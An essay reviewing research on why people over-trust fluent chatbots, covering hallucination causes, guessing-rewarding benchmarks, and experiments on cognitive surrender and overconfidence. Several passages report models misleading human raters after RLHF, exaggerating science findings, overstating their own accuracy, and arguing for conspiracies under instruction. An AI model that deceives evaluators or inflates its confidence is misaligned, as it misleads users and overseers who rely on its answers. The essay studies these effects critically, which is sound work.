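People's tendency to associate ease with truth is at least partly learned. Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements where the hard-to-read ones were usually true. Afterwards, they were more inclined to believe hard-to-read statements. People therefore seem to rely on ease because, in their experience, statements that are easy to read have usually been true.

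A chatbot's answer is longer than these statements and usually new to the user, so any ease of reading has to come from correct grammar, conventional phrasing and clear order. The effect plausibly extends to such answers, but experiments with trivia can't establish that.

### Why the cue fails with chatbots

Talking easily and in detail about a subject usually takes some knowledge of it. Suppose a colleague gives a fluent answer 80% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong. By Bayes' rule,

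odds of being right, after a fluent answer = odds before × P(fluent | right) / P(fluent | wrong)

Suppose a colleague is twice as likely to sound fluent when right as when wrong. If their answer had a 50% chance of being right before they spoke, hearing it delivered fluently raises that chance to 67%. But if a chatbot writes fluently 99% of the time whether it is right or wrong, its fluency should leave the chance at 50%. A user who treats the chatbot like the colleague will over-trust its answer by 17 percentage points.

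High confidence in a fluent answer can still be justified, but by the chatbot's record on similar questions and not by its prose.

Other signs of doubt are missing too. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that people have practised since birth at reading one another's confidence. A furrowed brow or a slow reply suggests that a speaker is unsure, and a chatbot's user sees neither. (Chatbots do sometimes take longer to reply, but a long wait may only mean that the model is doing more computation.)

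People also ask whether a source has a reason to mislead them. According to *New sources of inaccuracy*, research attributes human misinformation to cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive, whereas chatbot hallucinations result from predicting likely words. A user who looks for a motive may find none and wrongly feel reassured. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new problem for those strategies.

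### Perfect grammar and unreliable facts

The same training gives a model nearly perfect grammar but much less reliable facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how much pattern there is to learn. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays don't, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in the autumn, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

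The paper's mathematical argument is that writing only true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. It imagines a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are errors chosen at random. The model's own probabilities serve as its verdicts: a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper then proves that

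error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The paper argues that δ is small after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It is therefore wrong about the valid half of the test, an error rate of 1/2. Here δ is zero, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A random date would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is consistent with this minimum.

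Facts that appear only once in the training text are a particular problem. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the share of observations that have occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Kalai and colleagues use it to argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

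A model can avoid all these errors by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the same research, uses this point to rebut the common belief that hallucinations are inevitable. It is harder to explain why later training, which is partly meant to reduce false statements, leaves models so prone to guessing.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the tests that developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets six of the 30 right, and scores 76. It ranks higher even though it gave 24 wrong answers and the first gave none.

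A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability p of being right, guessing pays on average only when

p − (1 − p) × k > 0, that is, when p > k / (1 + k)

When wrong answers carry no penalty, any chance of success makes guessing worthwhile. If each wrong answer lost one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The guessing model above would then score 52, and the cautious one would still score 70. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change how the main tests are scored. They argue that adding a few separate tests for hallucination would not be enough, because the main tests would still reward guessing. A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

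The practice they criticise was common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the most widely cited tests, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

However, this is a better explanation of why models answer at all than of why they sound sure. A model could write "this is only a guess" before its answer and still earn the point. Such tests do reward specific answers, since "sometime in autumn" earns nothing when the expected answer is a date. The preferences of human raters are a more likely cause of the assured tone.

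### Raters who prefer assured answers

After the first stage of training, developers commonly ask human raters which of two answers is better. They train a reward model to predict these preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. If raters can't check the facts and choose the more confident answer, the reward model will favour confident answers too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes this process and reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

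Experiments also provide evidence of the bias. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had models write more and less assertive answers, and found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive ones. They also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge models' answers under time limits. After training on human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks, but people approved more of their wrong answers. Together these results suggest that raters overlook confident errors, and that training on their feedback may make models' errors more convincing.

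Chatbots also use confident wording when they summarize accurate, cautious sources. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes an analysis of 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, in which six of ten models systematically overstated the original claims. A typical change was from "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective". The second wording is shorter and easier to read, but it omits information a patient would need to judge how far to trust it. Asking the chatbots to be more accurate made them exaggerate more often.

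### Chatbots' estimates of their own accuracy

A user who doubts an answer might ask the chatbot how sure it is. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon, including Oppenheimer, tested how well chatbots judge their own performance. People and four chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identified hand-drawn sketches. They estimated their scores before and after each task.

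Both the people and the chatbots were too confident beforehand. Afterwards, the people lowered their estimates, while the chatbots, if anything, tended to raise theirs. The most extreme case was Google's Gemini on the sketches. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.4. ChatGPT identified 12.5, about as many as the human participants.

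These results come from older models, since the researchers collected the data over two years and published in 2025. They also chose tasks on which a chatbot could not look up the answer. Oppenheimer expected that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web, answered correctly and judged its confidence accurately. The results are therefore most relevant to predictions and matters of interpretation.

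In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with reasoning questions generated automatically so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. The weaker models expressed about as much confidence as the stronger ones, so a user could not have chosen between them based on confidence. People answered 66% of the questions correctly and estimated that they had answered 70% correctly.

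This seems to conflict with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that models' internal confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy. But the studies differed in both the questions they used and the kind of confidence they measured. Sun and colleagues, like the Carnegie Mellon team, asked the models to state their confidence, and that statement is itself generated text, which need not match the model's internal probabilities.

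### Fluent errors against curt facts

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands published an experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* comparing how fluency and accuracy affect people's ratings of chatbots. They used chatbot conversations about *The Lord of the Rings* with high or low fluency, each with or without hallucinations, and tested how much participants knew about the subject. The main result, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, was that people rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

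Accuracy may still have affected the ratings. The two chatbots differed in both fluency and accuracy, and the equal ratings imply that the first chatbot's errors cancelled any gain from its fluency. This comparison alone can't show how large either effect was. If most participants missed the errors, the errors would have lowered the chatbot's ratings only a little, and a small advantage from fluency would have offset them, but fluency must have mattered a great deal if participants noticed the errors and still gave equal ratings.

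Rating a whole chatbot is also different from believing a particular statement. Someone might enjoy a well-written conversation about hobbits and rate it highly without believing every detail. The result is still worrying for anyone who uses ratings to choose or train chatbots, because the scores would not have identified the accurate chatbot.

### Explanations that persuade

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied answers that people could not easily check. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

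One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model generates on the way to its answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth saw an explanation in favor of the answer, which another model wrote afterwards. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
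|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The table supports this only weakly. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, and reasoning traces did not raise it. Both raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points. What the paper calls false trust, shown in the last column, was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Participants who saw the reasoning trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, as did those who saw both sides, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer.

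Participants who saw two-sided explanations over-relied least, accepting 46.9% of wrong answers. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a 7-point difference between two groups. The clearest finding in the table is that participants who saw only the answer accepted over half of the wrong ones, which means fluent explanations aren't necessary for over-reliance.

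After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and about 44% of those were wrong. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were accurate, compared with 55.8% when they found it helpful. Participants may have mistaken a sense of understanding for evidence that the answer was right. But those who had already decided that an answer was right may also have been more inclined to call its explanation helpful.

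### Evaluators who counted references

Even people asked to find errors can judge answers by how they sound. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three evaluators assess answers from four chatbots in three rounds. The questions covered recent events in the first round, everyday problems such as a bus passenger's rights after a delay in the second, and things that did not exist in the third.

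The evaluators tended to give high scores to long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links did not work. One complained that an answer was too brief, although the researchers considered it complete. The answers varied greatly in length. On the bus question, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, wrote 386. In the third round, Gemini correctly stated that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field as if they answered the question, and none of the evaluators objected.

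The paper concludes that evaluators relied more on these surface cues as the tasks became denser. The design can't really show this, because the topics and scoring forms also changed from round to round. The greater attention to references in the second round may also have arisen because the researchers dropped credibility and citations from the first round's analysis, after a mistake in pasting the citations into that round's materials.

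The study had only three evaluators, all members of the research team, so it can't show how common this behaviour is either. It is more useful as a description of how checking goes wrong. The evaluators were academics who knew the purpose of the experiment, yet they sometimes relied on the number of references instead of opening them.

### Is fluency really the cause?

To show that fluency makes people believe a chatbot, an experiment would have to vary how easy an answer is to read while keeping its content, length, tone and stated confidence the same. Few studies of chatbots do this, even approximately.

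| Study | What differed | What makes the result hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and Schwarz | Readability of single sentences | No chatbot, and no connected text |
| Radboud University | Fluency and presence of errors | A curt answer may also be shorter or less polite |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and expressed confidence | Longer answers also contained more detail |
| Palod and colleagues | Type of explanation | Length, content and the model that wrote it all varied |
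| Oliveira and colleagues | Topics and scoring forms | Length and references varied with the chatbot |

Zhang (2024), in the undergraduate thesis *Chatting with Online Agent*, varied the fluency of both human-written and AI-generated text. Participants tended to trust the fluent versions of each. The evidence is qualitative, from people thinking aloud as they read, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. But it suggests that the effect isn't specific to AI text.

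In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) varied expressions of uncertainty and human-like language in an experiment with 606 participants, and the results were less simple than they had predicted. Conversational tone can increase trust in false information, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, but a friendly answer is not necessarily easier to read.

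Ease of reading alone does not easily explain the effect of length. A long explanation takes more effort to read than a bare answer, so people should believe it less, but Steyvers and colleagues found that they believe it more. Oppenheimer found in 2006 that needlessly long words made readers think an author less intelligent, as we would expect if people trust what is easy to read. Readers of a long answer probably assume instead that someone who can say a lot about a subject must know it. Making chatbots write more simply would not change that assumption, and shorter answers might still persuade people through simple, confident sentences.

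A numerical confidence rating can increase over-trust even without confident wording. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues had people answer yes-or-no questions, estimate their chance of being right, and then revise both after seeing a model's answer. Some also saw the model's confidence as a number. Seeing the answer made people more accurate, but it raised their confidence even more, and their overconfidence roughly doubled from about 4 points. Adding the number nearly tripled it, with no significant further gain in accuracy. The effect was strongest on questions where people had been unsure of their own answers, which is also where the model's answers helped them most.

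The opposite kind of experiment uses the same fluent models and varies whether they argue for something true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants even rated the models that promoted a conspiracy as more informative. But when the researchers told the models to use only accurate information, their arguments for conspiracies became much less effective. The models could presumably still write just as well, so fluency alone had not persuaded people. Participants had also been responding to the evidence the models offered, and they had no way of knowing that much of it was false.

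## How people adopt a chatbot's answer without checking it

Someone with a question and a chatbot at hand can work out the answer alone, adopt the chatbot's answer, ask the chatbot and then check its answer, or admit that they don't know. Their choice depends partly on how convincing the chatbot sounds and partly on how much time and effort each option takes.

### What an instant answer changes

Suppose a right answer saves a person ten minutes and a wrong one wastes ten. Without a chatbot, they could think for two minutes and have a 40% chance of being right, or look the answer up in 15 minutes. A chatbot answers in half a minute and is right 80% of the time. Checking its answer takes another five minutes and always leads to the right one.

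| Choice | Chance of being right | Minutes spent | Expected value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 40% | 2 | −4 |
| Say "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt the chatbot's answer | 80% | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Ask the chatbot and check | 100% | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Without the chatbot, this person should say "I don't know". With it, they should adopt its answer unchecked, unless it is right less than 75% of the time on questions like this one, in which case checking is better. A user who believes the chatbot is right 80% of the time, when it is really right 60% of the time, will skip a check that was worth making.

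People also overestimate how much time a chatbot saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. One group of Americans predicted that a chatbot would save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. When other people did the tasks, those with the chatbot were only 7.5 seconds faster, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier versions, chatbot users were 10 seconds slower, because writing a prompt and reading the reply took longer than doing the task.

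The chatbot did reduce mental effort, from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale, so people who use one for simple sums may be saving effort more than time. Using it also made people more likely to choose it later. Those who had done two tasks with the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that was secretly wrong

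In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the result.

Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

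In Study 1, 121 people solved the puzzles alone in a university laboratory, and 238 could use or ignore a chatbot beside each puzzle. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short justification.

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including the puzzles on which they ignored it.

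The 79.8% figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall. Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where its advice was wrong, so if it made no difference to the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where they did consult it. Out of 100 puzzles where they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer on about 80, but the chatbot caused only about 27 of those errors, and they would have made the other 53 anyway.

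Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, summarised the results by saying that the danger lay in deference to AI, not in AI itself. But deference also produced the 25-point gain on the other puzzles, so participants would have missed that gain if they had refused to follow the chatbot.

Afterwards, participants rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 without the chatbot and 77.0 with it, and confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. About half of the chatbot's answers were right, so people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, 5 or 6 points more than people without it. That justified some of the 11.7-point rise in confidence, but if the ratings can be read as percentages, roughly half of the rise was unwarranted.

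### Time pressure, money and feedback

Study 2 tested whether people in a hurry would defer more to the chatbot. All 485 participants had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others, so on average the chatbot did little to reduce the loss. People who used it at least twice lost only 8 or 9 points. When the chatbot was right, they solved 71.3% of the puzzles even with the time limit, but when it was wrong they solved 12.1%.

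The time limit did not clearly make people less critical. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. They seem to have lacked time to find a better answer. In the combined data from all three experiments, people who consulted a wrong chatbot under time pressure rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without a time limit.

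In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they overrode it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

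| Puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Even with payment and feedback, people were much less accurate when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked without it. The same people received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each. The feedback may have mattered more, since it let participants discover that the chatbot made mistakes. Participants rated their confidence after each answer, and they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

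### Who follows wrong answers

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. In Study 1, the odds were about three and a half times as high for someone one standard deviation higher on the trust scale. But participants filled in that scale after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot and, without feedback, had no reason to think its answers were wrong.

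People with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed the chatbot's wrong answers less often. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, consulted the chatbot less often and did better on the puzzles where it was wrong. In the combined data from all three experiments, they were also less likely to follow a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot, although Study 1 alone did not show this reliably.

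Shaw and Nave suggest that people surrender because they treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative, but their experiments never compared fluent answers with awkward ones. They also didn't test whether human-like cues cause surrender, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. No group in their experiments received the same wrong answers from a person or a search engine, so part of the effect may come from having any answer on the screen.

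The researchers also did not observe how much thought participants gave to an answer before adopting it. They counted every wrong answer a participant followed as surrender, even though this would include cases where someone checked the chatbot's reasoning carefully and made the same mistake.

### Saying "I don't know"

Declining to answer because one does not know is called suspension of judgment. Shaw and Nave did not measure it, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made it their main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline any question. Little text online describes such details, and the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them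 wrong.

In Study 1a, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The chatbot failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers in Study 1b. The shares were then 44% without the chatbot and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically beside every question.

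| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no chatbot | Declined, chatbot | Right, no chatbot | Right, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Some people must have given up an answer that they knew or would have guessed correctly when they used the chatbot. In Study 3 without money, people working alone declined 32 of every 100 questions, got 28 right and got 40 wrong. With the chatbot, they declined 2, got 11 right and got 87 wrong. Of the 47 additional wrong answers, 30 correspond to the fall in "I don't know" and 17 to the fall in right answers.

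Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on advice, in which people typically move only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards an adviser's. But those people already had an opinion, and many participants in the film experiments probably had none.

The fall in accuracy may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers accepted vague answers. One question was which vehicle a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. The full answer is a 2008 blue Toyota Aygo, but "a car" also counted as right, and someone guessing alone could easily write that. Step 3.5 Flash's answer was a Fiat 500, so anyone who copied it was presumably wrong. This doesn't affect the finding about suspension, which depends only on whether people gave an answer.

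In Study 2, without a financial incentive, people working alone reported average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, close to the 28% of questions they answered correctly. With the chatbot, average confidence was 75.9, while accuracy was 10%. Participants rated their confidence even when they declined to answer, which probably lowered the average for people working alone, but not by much. If all those ratings had been zero, average confidence in the remaining answers would still have been only about 36.

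### What money changed

Putting money at stake made people consult the chatbot less. In Study 2, they consulted it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions with money at stake and 5.44 without. In Study 3, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. In both studies, people with the chatbot also gave more right answers when money was at stake, even though the advice was the same.

In Study 3, when money was at stake, people working alone got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, losing an average of about half a cent per question. People with the chatbot got 16% right and 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Both groups would have lost nothing if they had declined every question.

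Before collecting the data, the researchers publicly preregistered a prediction that money would make people decline questions more often and that the chatbot would weaken this effect. The second part failed in all three experiments. In Study 3, for example, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without the chatbot and by 6 points with it, a difference small enough to be chance. In relative terms, money had the larger effect on people with the chatbot, whose share of declined questions rose from 2% to 8%. They were much less willing to say "I don't know", but they still took the cost of a mistake into account.

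In Study 4, participants saw the advice without requesting it, and the results were almost the same as when they could choose to request it. This is unsurprising, since participants in the earlier experiments had requested advice for most questions. But it suggests that the effect does not depend on deliberately consulting a chatbot, which matters for the AI summaries that now appear above search results.

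### Judging one's own performance

People who use a chatbot can overestimate how well they are doing with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave participants 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and required them to send ChatGPT at least one prompt about each. In the first study, 246 people got 12.98 questions right on average but thought they had got 16.50.

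Many participants did little to check ChatGPT's answers. When describing how they had used it, 59% said they relied on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. About three-quarters of the 11,944 prompts participants sent were copies or near-copies of the questions.

The first study had no group working without ChatGPT, so the researchers compared the results with those of an earlier sample. For the second study, they recruited one group to work with ChatGPT and one to work without it, and offered extra pay for accurate self-estimates.

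| Second study | Questions right, out of 20 | Participants' own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ChatGPT (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |

People overestimated their scores by nearly the same amount with and without ChatGPT, because it raised their scores by 3.6 questions and their estimates by 3.5. They were also about equally bad at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with average AUCs of 0.62 and 0.61. So the headline of the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's news item, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, goes beyond the evidence.

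The news item also reports that people who knew more about AI were more overconfident. The correlation is real, but participants' ratings of their own technical understanding of AI accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how much they overestimated their scores. People who overrate their reasoning may also overrate their knowledge of AI, which would produce the same correlation.

Other tasks have given different results. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, participants made diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of help, and the confidence of those with no help most closely matched their accuracy.

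The results may differ because people raise their confidence by about as much as they expect a chatbot to help. On the law school questions it did help, so the higher estimates were justified. On the film questions it was nearly always wrong, and confidence rose far above accuracy. If so, people become overconfident more because they misjudge how good the chatbot is at the task than because they fail to monitor themselves.

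### When following a chatbot is reasonable

A serious objection to the experiments on surrender and suspension is that the participants may have been behaving sensibly. It is rational to defer to a source that is usually right, as people do with doctors, encyclopedias and calculators. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note in *Is AI making us stupid?* that people have long relied on tools to support their thinking, and argue that the risks of AI depend on how people use it. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is "not inherently irrational". In both experiments, the researchers needed a chatbot that was wrong much more often than users had reason to expect, so they gave it hidden instructions or chose questions it would get wrong.

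Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was almost always wrong. But participants didn't know it was wrong, and whether a decision is rational depends on what the person could know. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on Monica's car but were often right on the other questions. Someone used to those systems could reasonably expect a chatbot to be right more than half the time, which is enough to make its answer worth adopting when the possible gain and loss are both 10 cents.

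The effect of money is harder to reconcile with the objection. When a mistake cost 10 cents, participants consulted the chatbot less and gave more right answers. Advice was free, so if they had already been weighing it properly, they would have had no reason to consult it less. At least some of them must have had knowledge or doubts that they hadn't bothered to use when nothing was at stake.

Even so, users might be better off with a chatbot than without one. The results of Study 1 by Shaw and Nave allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be for this to be true. If it is right with probability p, the average accuracy of people who have access to it is 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p). This equals the 45.8% that people achieved alone when

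71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

p = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36

On these puzzles, access to the chatbot raises average accuracy whenever the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so people with access to it did better on average than people without it, despite the wrong answers they followed.

If participants had adopted every answer, the chatbot would have had to be right at least 45.8% of the time to help. The actual break-even point was about 10 percentage points lower because participants rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, though their scrutiny was weak.

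The calculation assumes that users behave the same way at every error rate, but they probably don't. They may stop checking altogether when a chatbot is nearly always right, and learn to ignore one that is often wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues likewise say that nobody has tested whether suspension falls as much when the advice is usually right. The assumption matters less for the break-even point, because even if users stopped checking completely and adopted every answer, the chatbot would need to be right only 46% of the time.

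How well people do alone matters more. In Study 3, the same calculation gives a break-even accuracy for the chatbot of about 31% for people without payment or feedback and about 53% for people with both. The second group solved 64.2% of the puzzles alone and 63.3% with a chatbot that was right half the time, so the chatbot did not improve their results. An expert would need an even more accurate chatbot to benefit from using it.

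### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, access to it turns about 22.7 wrong answers per 100 puzzles into right ones and about 1.4 right answers into wrong ones. The new mistakes would have to be about 16 times as serious as the ones it prevents before access did more harm than good. That is unlikely with puzzles, but it could happen with medical questions if the mistakes people make on their own were harmless, such as seeing a doctor unnecessarily, and the chatbot's were dangerous.

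Shaw and Nave compared using a chatbot only with answering alone, and didn't study people who declined to answer. Where "I don't know" is a good option, a chatbot can increase the number of right answers and still leave people worse off. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, someone alone gets 30 right and 10 wrong and declines 60. With a chatbot they answer all 100 and get 60 right and 40 wrong. That doubles their right answers, but if a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses two, their score falls from 10 to −20.

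The break-even point also applies separately to each kind of question, and even a chatbot with high average accuracy may fall below it on a few kinds. The film questions were an extreme case. A user who can't recognise such questions will keep following the chatbot on them, but refusing to use chatbots at all would be a poor response, since users would lose the benefit on everything else.

The calculation also covers only the answers people give while they have the chatbot, not what they can do later without it. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2024) in which students did 48% better at mathematics with ChatGPT, but 17% worse than a control group in exams. Cash and colleagues similarly conclude that letting AI do one's thinking can hinder learning a skill and weaken existing skills. This may not matter to someone who only needs the answer, but for a student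 the loss of skill can outweigh the benefit, and it would also gradually make them worse at noticing when the chatbot is wrong.

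## How conversation and human-likeness affect trust

Chatbots answer in conversation, and people bring to it habits they learned from talking with one another. Researchers have tested how much those habits matter by varying how friendly or human a program seems. Interest in the question dates back to the first chatbot, which could not provide factual information.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Users typed a sentence, and the program typed a reply. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program simply searched each sentence for keywords and used a reply template attached to one of them. One template turned any sentence beginning "I am" into a question beginning "How long have you been", followed by the rest of the user's sentence, whatever it was. If the program found no keyword, it gave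 a stock reply such as "please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum noted that this assumption comes from the speaker, as do any background knowledge and insight they attribute to their conversation partner.

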